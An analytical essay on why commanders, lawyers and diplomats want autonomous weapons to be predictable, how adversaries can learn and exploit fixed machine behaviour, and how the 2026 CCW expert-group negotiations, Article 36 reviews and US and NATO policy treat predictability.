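# Predictable Autonomous Systems: Why Commanders Require Them and How Adversaries Exploit Them

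## How fixed behaviour gives an adversary something to learn

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a study for the Center for a New American Security, defines an autonomous system as a machine that, once activated, performs a task on its own. This definition covers toasters and thermostats as well as missiles. Armed forces use autonomous systems to patrol borders, shoot down incoming rockets faster than a crew could react, and hunt for enemy radars. Commanders, weapons lawyers and diplomats want these machines to behave predictably, so that people can judge beforehand what a machine will do and take responsibility for it afterwards. The same predictability helps an adversary, who can use it to avoid the machine, lure it into a trap or make it waste its ammunition.

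States have spent more than a decade trying to define autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The convention's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) revised its draft from session to session. The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), characterises such a weapon as one or more weapons combined with other technology into a working system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator stepping in to carry out those tasks. A weapon can still fall into this category if an operator sets the target's parameters beforehand.

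The group's chair explained how to read the final wording in September 2026, a few hours before the experts adopted their report. According to the automatic United Nations transcript, the characterisation depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. Personnel who name only a class of targets and let the machine find particular objects within it are still using an autonomous weapon.

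The Harpy, a munition made by the Israeli company IAI, shows how people and machines divide the work of choosing targets. Aurel Sari, a law professor at the University of Exeter, describes it in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). A crew can launch the Harpy into an area without knowing where any target is. It circles, searches for radar emissions, compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence signatures, and dives on a confirmed match. If the radar stops emitting, the Harpy breaks off its attack. People decided in advance that active hostile radars were military objectives, assembled the library and set how confident a match had to be, while the machine picks out the individual radar.

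### Policies, fixed and random

A system's policy is the rule that determines what it does based on what it observes. Engineers can write the rule by hand, such as "dive if the signal matches, and break off if it stops". A computer can also learn the rule, or part of it, from data. For example, the SPICE-250, a weapon made by the Israeli company Rafael, has a mode that learns the characteristics of target types before a strike and then matches its camera view against them. A learned rule usually exists only as a large set of numbers, which nobody can read the way they would read written instructions.

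A deterministic policy is a function, *a* = π(*o*), that maps what the system observes, *o*, to an action, *a*, so the same observation always produces the same action. A stochastic policy gives each possible action a probability, π(*a* | *o*), and the system draws its action from that distribution. The same observation can then lead to different actions on different occasions, although their probabilities stay the same.

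Suppose a drone guards a border fence divided into four sectors, spending 15 minutes over each in order, starting at midnight. Its owner can tell a helicopter crew that the drone will be over the second sector at 2.20, so the crew can keep clear. A smuggler who has watched the fence for two or three nights can also predict this, and he crosses the fourth sector at 2.20. If the drone instead picks a sector at random every 15 minutes, with equal probability, a smuggler who needs one of those 15-minute periods to cross and can't see the drone when he sets out has a one in four chance of meeting it, however many nights he has watched. The drawback is that the helicopter crew can't predict where the drone will be either.

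Choosing sectors at random is not enough by itself, either. If the draw sends the drone to the first sector 70% of the time and to each of the others 10% of the time, the smuggler can learn those odds by counting its visits and cross the fourth sector at a risk of one in ten. A stochastic policy that never changes is still fixed behaviour, because an adversary can learn its probabilities even though he can't predict the next move.

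### Why software is easier to learn than soldiers

An adversary learns a machine's policy by recording what the machine could observe and what it then did. With enough of these records, the adversary can build a model that predicts the machine's next action, then search for the plan that does best against that model. Game theorists call such a plan a best response, and exploitability measures how much more it gains than the opponent could have gained against optimal play. Chess players and football coaches prepare for opponents similarly. Several features of software make this preparation faster and keep it useful for longer.

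As long as nobody changes a system's policy, a record of a situation and the system's response collected in March is as useful in June. Scharre observes that autonomous systems "will do precisely what they are programmed to do", and that they cannot step outside their instructions and apply common sense when the situation has changed. He calls this brittleness. He was mainly concerned with accidents, where a machine meets circumstances that its designers never imagined, but an adversary can produce those circumstances on purpose and repeat them the following night. The adversary's forecasts will contain errors, because wind and light vary and a learned policy can react sharply to a small difference. A smuggler trying to cross a fence can tolerate those errors, since he only needs odds good enough to make the crossing worth trying.

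Copies of an autonomous system also behave alike. Scharre warned that if one weapon has a way of failing, others of the same type may share it, and a military could see large numbers of them fail at once. Similarly, a trick that works on one drone should work on others running the same policy, wherever the ground and equipment are similar. An enemy can also learn faster, because fifty such drones patrolling fifty stretches of fence give an observer as many sorties in one night as a single drone gives in fifty. Lessons about human patrols carry over less well because their leaders differ, with some lazy and others suspicious.

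An adversary who captures a drone with its software intact can also connect it to a simulator and test it repeatedly until they find a situation it handles badly. The testing puts no one at risk, and the drone's owner doesn't learn of it. A captured soldier may reveal orders and routines, but engineers can't test him this way. Without an intact copy, the adversary can try to build a less accurate imitation from recorded encounters. Owners have some defences, such as encrypting the software. The December 2025 rolling text lists self-destruct and self-deactivation mechanisms among the measures for keeping a weapon under human control, and a weapon that destroys itself also leaves less for the enemy to study.

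Most software cannot detect that someone is studying it. A sentry who hears the same noise from the same bushes three nights running will probably tell his sergeant, but a drone will keep investigating the same false alarm unless its designers have programmed it to count repeats. People who review the drone's logs can also spot the pattern, provided the logs reach them. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives operations where communications are degraded or denied as the reason militaries would want autonomous weapons, and in those conditions the people who might have noticed the pattern are out of contact with the drone.

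Human units also have habits, so their difference from machines is easy to exaggerate. Armies train soldiers in drills so that they act alike under fire. Convoys leave after breakfast, guards change on the hour, and commanders repeat what worked last time. Some of these habits outlast the people who started them because they are written into manuals. Machines can even be easier to change. An owner who discovers that the enemy has learned a pattern can, in principle, send new software to the whole fleet overnight, while retraining an army takes months.

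The two cases differ mostly when nobody in charge has spotted the problem. Soldiers get bored, vary their routes, talk about a near miss and grow wary of a particular bend in the road, so the enemy's knowledge of them goes out of date without any order from above. A fixed policy stays the same until somebody decides to change it. Scharre bases his account of brittleness on how such systems work, and he does not measure how fast an enemy would learn one. He could hardly have done so in 2016, when he wrote that autonomous weapons "generally do not exist". By September 2026 countries were already developing and using weapons able to select targets and apply force without human intervention, according to *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, an Agence France-Presse report in Citizen Digital.

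The owner of a deterministic machine may still be unable to foresee what it will do. Scharre argued that as autonomous weapons grow more complex, their operators may find it harder to understand the limits of their behaviour and to predict when they will fail. The owner has to worry about every situation in which the machine might misbehave, while an enemy needs to find only one. An enemy with a captured copy and a good simulator could therefore find a weak point that the owner has never seen.

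### Learning a machine's behaviour and fooling its sensors

An adversary can defeat a machine by exploiting its behaviour even when the machine perceives everything correctly. The best-known attacks instead deceive its perception. An inflatable tank can fool a camera, and a pattern of paint can lead an image-recognition program to mistake a truck for a bus.

The Harpy can illustrate both. Suppose a defender sets up a cheap transmitter that imitates an air-defence radar, and the munition dives on it. That is sensor deception: the signal matched the library, and the thing behind the signal was not a radar. Now suppose the defender has learned that the munition breaks off when a radar stops emitting. The radar crew switches off as the Harpy approaches and switches on again after it has gone, or run out of fuel. Nobody has deceived the munition about anything. The radar really did stop emitting,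 and the munition followed its rule. (Sari describes the rule; the two defenders are hypothetical.)

Better sensors help against the fake transmitter but not against the crew that switches off, because that crew is exploiting its knowledge of the rule. An enemy will often combine the two methods, for instance by placing a decoy where it has learned that a patrol drone always goes to look. The decoy then works partly because the drone reacts to it so dependably. Scharre listed "enemy behavioral manipulation" alongside hacking among the things that could turn autonomous weapons against their own side. Hacking is different because it alters the machine, whereas exploiting the machine's behaviour leaves it unchanged.

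### Who needs to know what the machine will do

The owner cannot simply make the machine as erratic as possible to confuse the enemy, because many other people depend on predicting what it will do.

Scharre divides effective control over an autonomous system into two abilities: predicting how it will behave in the place where it operates, including when it will fail, and correcting it when it goes wrong. Once the radio link is lost, the commander can no longer correct the system and must rely on prediction alone. Even then, the commander cannot predict everything. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person operating an autonomous weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, contrasted this with a bullet, whose path is distinct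 and predictable, in remarks carried by WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

Testers need a system to behave in the field as it did on the range, which is already difficult to ensure because the possible interactions within a complex system and with its surroundings are too many to check. Lawyers have to decide before anyone uses a weapon whether its effects can be anticipated and limited, a condition that states wrote into the rolling text. Investigators have to work out why a machine acted as it did after something has gone wrong. A deterministic policy helps them greatly if the machine recorded its inputs, because they can run those inputs again and get the same decision.

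Civilians never see the software, but they need to know which places, vehicles and conduct will keep them safe. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers, then returns to purely civilian use before the strike. To reduce the risk of such a strike, the ICRC wants states to use autonomous weapons only against things that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Allies with aircraft and troops in the same area need to know enough to avoid collisions and friendly fire, often without the owner letting them inspect the system.

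Telling all these people what to expect also risks informing the enemy, who hears whatever an army announces to villagers and can benefit from leaks at an ally's headquarters. But they do not all need the same information. The helicopter crew at the fence wants to know where the drone will be at 2.20. Families living nearby would be content to know that it never fires on their side, which does not reveal its route. The investigator can wait until morning for information. Anyone who buys, tests or regulates these machines therefore has to ask what about them should be predictable, and to whom.

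## What weapons law and military policy mean by predictability

The states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons. In the last week of that work, in Geneva at the start of September 2026, they were still divided over the words "predictable", "reliable", "traceable" and "explainable". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) is a transcript of the session on the morning of 2 September, and other transcripts cover the rest of the week. Speech-recognition software produced the transcripts, which have no official status, so they are more reliable for each state's position than for its exact words.

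### The four adjectives

Reliability, predictability, traceability and explainability have no settled legal meaning. According to United Nations transcripts, the British delegate said so about three of them on the afternoon of 2 September, while noting that they are common technical terms and appear in many statements on responsible use. The next afternoon, a delegation from Nottingham University proposed definitions for all four. The proposal defines reliability as the probability that a weapon functions correctly and has the effects its users anticipate, and predictability as people's ability to dependably anticipate its outputs, behaviour and performance under foreseeable conditions of use. It defines traceability as recording, keeping and reconstructing the weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour, and explainability as people's ability to understand them.

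If a munition that searches for rocket launchers mistakes one lorry in twenty for a launcher, that error rate describes its reliability. If the mistakes happen only when a lorry carries long pipes, the crew can predict them and keep the munition away from building sites. If nobody can find a pattern, the crew know how often the munition will make a mistake but not which lorry it will hit. A log of the camera image and match score makes a mistake traceable, and showing that the pipes raised the score explains it. A weapon can have one of these properties without another. For example, a munition that always lands forty metres short is predictable but unreliable.

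"Traceable" causes the most confusion. The British delegate said that the term generally means people can reconstruct a system's life cycle, the data behind it and the logic of its decisions, not that investigators can trace a strike back to the officer responsible, as the word suggests. This meaning is close to explainability, and the UK suggested keeping only "explainability".

### Why an attacker has to foresee a weapon's effects

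The law of armed conflict, which diplomats usually call international humanitarian law, does not list predictability among its rules. The case for predictability rests on the judgments those rules require attackers to make before an attack. Suppose a commander is considering sending that munition to search ten square kilometres for an hour, with a village at one edge.

A commander using an autonomous munition must first satisfy the rule of distinction, under which attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives. The law of armed conflict also forbids indiscriminate attacks, including those with a weapon whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. She therefore needs to know what kinds of object the munition will strike and how it is likely to respond to a civilian vehicle such as a farm lorry.

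Under the proportionality rule, she also may not attack if she expects civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage she anticipates. She therefore has to predict both the harm and the advantage. With an artillery shell she predicts them for one place and one moment, but with the munition she has to predict them for every place where it could find a launcher during the hour, including the lane behind the village school.

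Under the rule on precautions, the commander must also take feasible steps to reduce civilian harm, such as choosing a different weapon or waiting until dark, and she must call off an attack if it turns out to be unlawful. She cannot choose between two weapons without some forecast of what each would do. If the munition loses its radio link, she can no longer call off the attack, so her original judgment has to hold for the full hour.

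A commander can make all this easier by restricting the munition to a smaller area, a shorter search and a narrower list of targets, which leaves fewer possible strikes to assess. The Geneva drafts include similar limits on targets, duration, area and scale.

Several delegations concluded that attackers must be able to predict a weapon's effects. Utrecht University's delegation called predictability an implicit operational necessity, because the duties of proportionality and precaution assume that attackers can foresee effects. Switzerland's delegate asked how anyone could assess collateral damage without being able to predict what a system would do. Israel's delegate disagreed, arguing that the law requires reasonable efforts to estimate civilian harm from the information available, but does not separately require that a weapon's effects be foreseeable. Unexpected things often happen in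 battle, he said, and a rule that ignored this would be impossible to follow.

Israel has a fair point about the wording. The treaty article on indiscriminate attacks refers to effects that an attacker cannot limit, and "anticipated" is an addition. But Israel's reading still requires commanders to estimate a weapon's effects, which they cannot do without some basis for an estimate. The two readings give different results for weapons whose effects people can foresee only roughly. A commander who made a reasonable estimate and turned out to be badly wrong would have complied with the law as Israel describes it. With "anticipated" added, the law might have barred her from using the weapon.

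### Legal review

States are supposed to ask these questions about a weapon long before a commander does. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires parties to the treaty to conduct a legal review of any new weapon they study, develop, acquire or adopt. The review determines whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The United States, Israel and Türkiye have not joined the protocol, although the United States reviews new weapons anyway. Ukraine's delegate said that some states outside the protocol have effective review procedures while some parties have none.

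The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, copied the Article 36 wording into his August suggestions at the request of several states. Türkiye did not want language from a treaty it had not joined, and the United States objected to "must" and asked for wording that the group had agreed on in 2019. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair reworked the paragraph in the draft of 3 September to allow for states' differing obligations. Russia and the United States both resisted a further sub-paragraph that would extend reviews to weapons that a state modifies after adopting them.

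Reviewers assess a weapon before anyone has used it in combat, so they depend on tests. They can learn most of what they need to know about a rifle on a range, but an autonomous munition may behave well in the desert where its makers tested it and badly in a town. The drafts therefore recommend testing and evaluation, including in simulations. In his August wording, the chair no longer described these simulations as "realistic", because he thought it unclear what made one realistic. Australia, Mexico and Ireland wanted the word back, and the ICRC suggested "representative" instead. Utrecht University's delegation also objected to the removal of "variable" before "environments", arguing that a state could then test in a few settings unlike the ones where it would fight. These are arguments about predictability, since a test predicts how a weapon will behave only in conditions similar to those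 of the test.

The article does not require a state to publish its reviewers' findings. The Geneva text only encourages states to exchange good practice in conducting reviews, with safeguards for national security and commercial secrets.

### The UN wording in 2026

Two provisions of the draft directly concern predictability, and the ICRC described both in its August working paper. In the July draft's numbering, paragraph 32 prohibits the use of a lethal autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires, and paragraph 39(c) contains the four adjectives. The ICRC regards the two together as putting into practice the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

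Paragraph 32 is a prohibition, while paragraph 39 is a recommendation about what states "should" do while developing and fielding a weapon. Switzerland's delegate relied on that difference when he argued that the group could go beyond existing law in paragraph 39. A state that ignored the four adjectives would be departing from good practice, whereas one that used a weapon with effects it could not anticipate would be violating a prohibition, if the text ever became binding.

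The sub-paragraph went through three versions in two months, and its number changed as the chair rearranged the text.

| Version | How the weapon should identify, select and engage targets | What else states should ensure |
|---|---|---|
| July draft, 39(c) | Adequately predictably and reliably | Traceability and explainability |
| Chair's August suggestions, 40(c) | Predictably and reliably | Functioning and effects that are predictable, explainable and traceable |
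| Draft of 3 September, 39(c) | Adequately reliably | Predictability and traceability |

The August version was stricter in two ways. The chair removed "adequate" because he considered it ambiguous, and he extended the requirement from how a weapon operates to the effects it has. He restored "adequately" in September, but only for reliability, and he removed explainability.

Negotiations continued after that draft, and UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists the final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, as a separate document. The September wording in the table is therefore from a late draft and may differ from the text that states adopted. The chair presented the adopted report to a preparatory meeting the following week. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript, he described risk-reduction measures based on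 a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances, but he did not list the four adjectives.

### What the states disagreed about

Pakistan's delegate gave the fullest defence of the sub-paragraph. He pointed out that the text elsewhere requires people to determine, from a weapon's anticipated effects, that its use will comply with the law. This requires predictability, because they must be able to anticipate the weapon's behaviour, and reliability, because the determination is meaningful only if the weapon consistently behaves as anticipated. Other paragraphs require individual accountability and effective investigations, which he argued are impossible after the event unless the designers have built in traceability and explainability. On this account, the four concepts connect human control before an attack to accountability after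 it. Brazil, Ireland and the ICRC endorsed the argument.

Russia's delegate said his delegation did not understand exactly what the words meant or how states would apply them. Russia would find it difficult to accept even a mention of them without definitions, he said, but was willing to help write some. His complaint has some force, since the UK agreed that the words had no distinct legal meaning and India said much the same about "explainable" and "traceable". The Nottingham definitions partly answer the complaint by explaining what kind of thing predictability is, but they do not specify how much of it a weapon needs.

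The argument over "adequately" and "sufficiently" was about that quantity. Türkiye's delegate said that absolute predictability was not a realistic standard for learning systems, and that the text, read literally, would require a guarantee nobody could give for any complex system, including human-operated ones. France, Singapore and Japan wanted "adequately" or "sufficiently", while the UK asked for "sufficiently". Australia's delegate was more specific, saying that a system should be predictable enough to inform human judgment and keep the weapon's functioning and effects within the law. This standard depends on how the weapon is used, so a munition in an empty stretch of sea needs to be predictable in far fewer respects than one near a village.

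By the following day Pakistan had accepted that absolute predictability was unattainable and was open to a qualifier. Türkiye complained that the new draft had attached "adequately" to the wrong word, so "predictable" was still unqualified. Hardly anyone was arguing that predictability had to be guaranteed, and the two delegations were closer on this question than their statements suggest.

The American objection was more fundamental. On 2 September the US delegate said that humanitarian law contains no abstract requirement to understand a weapon, and that each measure had to connect to existing rules on attack. His replacement text, which did not include the word "predictable", would have had states use testing to assess a weapon's reliability, so that people could understand its capabilities and anticipated effects and use it lawfully. The next afternoon the delegation said it preferred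 to delete 39(c) but was willing to keep working on the concepts. Israel supported deletion, singling out the word "traceable". Panama, Austria, Switzerland, Belgium and Peru were among those who opposed deletion.

Utrecht University's delegation argued that most of the substance of paragraph 39(c) would survive its deletion, because the ban in paragraph 32 on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate already amounts to a predictability requirement, and the paragraphs on testing and bias deal with reliability. Traceability had the weakest support in the rest of the text, so the delegation proposed a sentence telling states to keep operational logs that would let them review how a weapon had functioned. The delegation seems right about predictability, since the prohibition in paragraph 32 does more for it than a recommendation in 39(c) could. But Israel wanted "anticipated" removed from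 paragraph 32, and the United States thought the paragraph unclear and a duplicate of others.

The chair's draft of 3 September kept "traceable" and dropped "explainable", the reverse of what the UK had suggested. Pakistan, Chile, Peru and Austria regretted losing "explainable". An investigator with the log of a learned policy can establish which inputs led to which action, but not necessarily why. Traceability alone is therefore not enough for holding people to account, which was Pakistan's purpose.

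### The November 2026 Review Conference

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, and the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, put the number of states at 128, according to Pakistan's Express Tribune. The report went to the convention's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva that November. It recommended that states endorse the elements, without prejudice to later discussions, and decide by consensus how to continue the work. Austria's delegate had told the preparatory meeting that another mandate merely to deliberate would solve nothing, and asked for a mandate to negotiate. Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion and saw no convincing case for new restrictions.

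According to Anews, a Turkish news outlet, states compromised on a two-year process in which a group of governmental experts will develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. They did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a treaty was still possible, but the Secretary-General had wanted a binding instrument concluded by the end of 2026.

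The ICRC regretted the outcome and repeated its call for a binding instrument that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restrict all others. Its working paper treats predictability as a way of enforcing the ban on indiscriminate attacks, so a weapon falls under the proposed prohibition if its user cannot foresee and limit whom it will harm. In its statement, as Anews reported it, the ICRC does not specify how uncertain a weapon's effects must be before it counts as unpredictable. The next group will have to decide whether to define this threshold more precisely than the word "adequately" does.

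### American and NATO policy

Armed forces also set rules for themselves. The main American one is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. Because it is internal policy, the department can change it without consulting Congress or other states. Under the 2023 edition, developers have to verify and test an autonomous weapon until they are confident that it functions as anticipated in realistic conditions against adaptive adversaries who take feasible countermeasures. The weapon should complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it should stop or ask an operator before continuing. Senior officials must approve certain weapons before development begins and again before units receive them.

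The Pentagon's standard of predictability is more demanding than the Geneva one in one respect, because its test conditions include an enemy who learns. A weapon might perform exactly as expected on a range and then fail once the enemy has learned when it turns back for fuel, and the developer should have foreseen this. In practice, testers may not be able to find a clever enough enemy, and the directive does not specify how much effort they must make.

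NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of artificial intelligence in October 2021: lawfulness; responsibility and accountability; explainability and traceability; reliability; governability; and bias mitigation. Predictability is not one of them, and the closest are reliability, which NATO ties to testing within well-defined uses, and governability, which includes the ability to detect unintended consequences and switch a system off. Each member applies these broad commitments through its own procedures, and they would not settle any of the disputes in Geneva.

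### Whether the enemy must be able to predict the weapon

None of these rules or policies requires a state to make its weapons predictable to an enemy. Neither 39(c) nor the Nottingham definition specifies who should be able to predict a weapon's behavior, but the delegations that addressed this named people on the weapon's own side. The ICRC referred to users, the United Arab Emirates to those in charge who have to make informed decisions, and the UK, discussing explainability, to people who decide on a system's development and use. Article 36 reviewers and Pentagon testers also work for the weapon's owner.

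The wider law also lets commanders surprise an enemy, and Additional Protocol I expressly permits ruses such as camouflage, decoys and misinformation. Attackers must give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, but only where circumstances permit, and armies commonly treat the need for surprise as a reason not to give one. A munition whose route nobody outside its headquarters could guess would break none of these rules, provided its commander could foresee what it might strike and what harm it might cause. Whether engineers can build a munition that is predictable to its commander but not to the enemy is a separate question.

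Two areas of law come closer to giving an enemy something to rely on. Under Amended Protocol II, the convention's rules on mines and booby traps, an army must record where it lays minefields. After active hostilities end, it must give the other side the information it has about mines in areas it no longer controls. By then the information has little military use, but it protects people who enter those areas.

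Surrender is a harder case because the enemy soldier needs to know during the battle how the weapon will respond. Attackers may not kill someone who has clearly shown that he is surrendering. A soldier knows roughly what will stop a human squad from firing, but he may have no idea whether a machine recognises raised hands, a dropped rifle or neither. The law doesn't require anyone to tell him which gesture works, and an army that published the gesture would encourage its enemy to fake it. The ICRC cites the danger to surrendering and wounded fighters as one reason to ban autonomous weapons that target people.

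## Predictable outcomes and predictable tactics

Whether a weapon is predictable depends on what is being predicted, who is predicting it and what they know. In the earlier example of a munition that searches ten square kilometres for rocket launchers for an hour, the commander may be confident that it will strike only launchers, inside that area and within the hour, and that its warhead endangers anyone within fifty metres. She can't predict which launcher it will find or from which direction it will dive. The launcher's crew care most about the direction and moment of the dive, because knowing those would let them shoot the munition down or drive away in time.

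Outcome predictability is how well a weapon's own side can foresee what it may strike, where, when and with what harm. Tactical predictability is how well an adversary can foresee the specific moves the weapon makes to produce those effects. A weapon can be high in one and low in the other because the two sides are forecasting different things.

The owner's and the launcher crew's forecasts also depend on what each of them knows. The owner has the software, the test results and the mission orders, while the crew have what they have seen, heard from other crews or recovered from wreckage. If the crew capture a working copy of the munition, their forecasts could improve quickly without any change to the munition. Outcome predictability concerns P(effects | what the owner knows), and tactical predictability concerns P(next move | what the enemy knows). If the munition chooses one of eight dive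 directions with equal probability, the crew's best guess is right one time in eight. The owner can't guess any better, but she may still be 99% sure that the munition will stay inside its area.

*CCW GGE.1 2019 WP.7* (2019), a working paper for the Geneva expert group, distinguishes two senses of predictability. In the narrow sense, it means knowing the process by which a system carries out its task. In the broad sense, it means knowing the outcome. Tactical predictability differs from both. An enemy could know the whole process, including the odds of each dive direction, and still be unable to predict which direction the next dive will take.

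### The UNIDIR study and the "predictability problem"

Most of the literature is about how well owners can predict their own systems. The fullest treatment is Arthur Holland Michel's *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). Holland Michel wants systems to be both predictable and understandable, meaning that they do what people expect, for reasons people can follow. According to a summary, *UNIDIR New Report on the Predictability and Understandability in Military AI*, the study recommends a common vocabulary and standard metrics for grading both qualities. Delegates in Geneva were still debating definitions in 2026.

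People can often predict a machine without understanding it. A crew that has launched the same type of munition five hundred times in the desert can say what it will do there, even if they know nothing about its software. Understanding helps when conditions change. If the crew know that the software looks for long, straight shapes, they can guess in advance that it will mistake a lorry carrying pipes for a launcher. The campaign group Article 36 argues that people lose predictability when they don't sufficiently understand a system. That claim seems too strong for a familiar desert range but about right for an unfamiliar town. Understanding doesn't guarantee prediction either, since a gambler can understand a roulette wheel perfectly and still not know where the ball will land.

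In *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a later summary of the institute's research, Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021) write that predictability and understandability are not fixed or universally measurable. Both depend on the environment and on how well the people involved can understand the system. Wood and Rebera (2026) similarly argue in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that a system may be transparent to its engineers but opaque in practice to a user who lacks their training. It may also be opaque in principle to everyone, for instance if it can rewrite its program during operation, so that nobody can be certain afterwards which code was running.

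The ethicist Wendell Wallach told the states in Geneva that only the laws of physics are absolutely predictable. Everything else is predictable to some degree, which people could in theory express as a probability. In *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2016), he defined a predictable weapon as one that behaves as anticipated within the task limits of its design and produces the intended result. The last condition is a problem because a munition that always lands forty metres short would count as unpredictable.

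Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, define predictability as the degree to which one can answer the question "what will an AI system do?" Their "predictability problem" covers correct as well as incorrect outcomes, because the test is whether anyone could have foreseen the outcome when the system was deployed. They argue that designers cannot account for every source of error, and that even an error-free system may produce results that are formally correct but unwanted. For example, a munition might correctly identify and strike a launcher that its crew have abandoned beside a refugee column.

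Neither definition specifies how predictable a weapon has to be. For Wallach, the answer depends partly on risk, the probability of a bad event multiplied by its consequences, so a degree of uncertainty that is tolerable in an autonomous machine gun would be intolerable in an autonomous ballistic missile. Taddeo and colleagues likewise want less risk to be accepted when an AI system supports decisions with a greater impact. They propose adapting the safety engineering principle of reducing risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable, but warn that this would not be enough on its own.

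### The argument that the conflict dissolves

If owners and enemies want to foresee different things, a weapon might be able to satisfy its owner without helping the enemy. The argument has four premises:

1. The law requires attackers to foresee a weapon's effects, and does not require them to foresee each of its movements.
2. An enemy gains mainly from foreseeing its moves.
3. An operating envelope, meaning limits on targets, area, time and force, can fix the effects while the weapon varies its moves inside those limits.
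4. The owner knows the envelope, and the enemy cannot work out the moves even if he knows it too.

It follows that the same weapon can be predictable to its owner and unpredictable to its enemy.

The legal premise is mostly right, but some rules govern how an attacker behaves as well as what they hit. For instance, disguising an attack drone with a red cross would be illegal even if the drone struck only tanks. An envelope therefore has to exclude some tactics as well as some outcomes.

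Military writers have long accepted that enemies exploit predictable moves. John Boyd, an American strategist, described combat as a repeating cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. *OODA Loops in Cyberspace* explains that he recognised that practised moves let a fighter go quickly from observation to action but make him predictable.

The case for the envelope is that it limits expected civilian harm even when the commander can't predict which action the weapon will take. Let *E* be the set of actions that the envelope permits, and *h*(*a*) the civilian harm that the commander expects from action *a*. A stochastic policy π that stays inside *E* has an average expected harm of Σ π(*a* | *o*) *h*(*a*), which can never exceed the largest *h*(*a*) in the set. A commander who finds the worst permitted action acceptable can therefore accept whichever action the weapon draws.

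This reasoning assumes that the limits hold. Software or hardware can often enforce limits on area, time and ammunition without recognising anything on the ground, whereas a limit on targets works only as well as the weapon recognises them. Wood and Rebera warn that users of an opaque system may be unable to set limits that prevent its mistakes, because they may not know what mistakes it could make. A commander can partly compensate by choosing a smaller area, which caps the damage from mistakes she has not foreseen, but she still needs to know who is inside it.

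### A missile that weaves

The argument is strongest for a missile heading for a fuel depot. The missile turns left and right at random, so an interceptor cannot calculate where to meet it, but the missile always ends at the depot. The commander can assess the depot, the warhead and the people nearby without knowing the turns.

If the defenders have guessed the missile's target, they also know that it must end up at the depot. A missile that can accelerate sideways at *A* metres per second squared can correct a sideways error of about ½*At*² in its last *t* seconds, if it has no sideways speed at the start. At 50 metres per second squared, about five times the acceleration of gravity, it can be 400 metres off its line with four seconds left and still hit. With one second left, it can be only 25 metres off. The missile can therefore deviate less as it approaches, which makes the problem much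 easier for guns beside the depot than for interceptors farther out.

The turns can also endanger civilians, because if an interceptor hits the missile over a town, the wreckage falls there. To prevent this, planners have to keep the weave away from the town, which narrows the space the defenders have to search.

### A swarm that chooses its route

Suppose twenty armed drones have to reach an ammunition store through one of three valleys. Some will malfunction and crash on the way. The planners expect crashes to kill nobody in the empty northern valley, one person in the middle valley and five in the southern valley, which has a village. The defenders can cover only one valley, and they know how likely the drones are to take each one.

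| Odds of north, middle and south | Expected civilian deaths | Chance that the defenders cover the right valley |
|---|---|---|
| One in three each | 2.0 | 33% |
| 45%, 45% and 10% | 0.95 | 45% |
| 50%, 50% and never | 0.5 | 50% |
| Always north | 0 | 100% |

Here the planners cannot vary the route without changing the attack's effects. Each step that makes the attack safer for civilians also makes it easier to stop. The rule on precautions requires the commander to have a military reason for keeping the southern valley among the possible routes. Getting more drones to the store might be one.

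The timing of the draw also affects what the commander knows at launch. If an officer draws the southern valley at headquarters before take-off, she knows that she is launching an attack with five expected deaths and must judge it on that figure. If the drones draw it in flight, she launches knowing only the average across the routes, which is two. The villagers face the same odds either way, so it would be strange if moving the draw into the software made the attack easier to justify. The safer rule is to include only routes that she would approve individually.

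Varying the timing raises the same difficulty. A bridge may be empty at three in the morning and full of commuters at eight, so a munition that destroys it at a random hour could kill no one or many people.

A swarm can also have effects that limits on individual drones do not prevent. Spazian and colleagues warn that hidden interactions among autonomous systems can create feedback loops and unintended risks. If each drone is allowed to drop one small bomb and all twenty choose the same building, the building next door may collapse even though every drone obeyed its limit. Planners would have to limit the force that the whole swarm can use against one place, and the drones would need a way to track the total.

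### Limits that the enemy uses as shelter

An envelope is itself a pattern that an enemy can exploit. If an army announces that its munitions never strike within 500 metres of a hospital, the enemy can park a launcher 400 metres from one. If it announces that they search for only an hour, he can keep the launcher in a barn for that long. He does not need to predict the weapon's individual manoeuvres, because he exploits its predictable outcomes. The second premise of the argument omits this kind of exploitation.

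The army could keep its limits secret, but an adversary may still infer them. If a launcher in the open has an even chance of surviving a sortie, six launchers in a row would survive near hospitals by luck only one time in 64. After seeing all six survive, the adversary would have good reason to suspect a rule.

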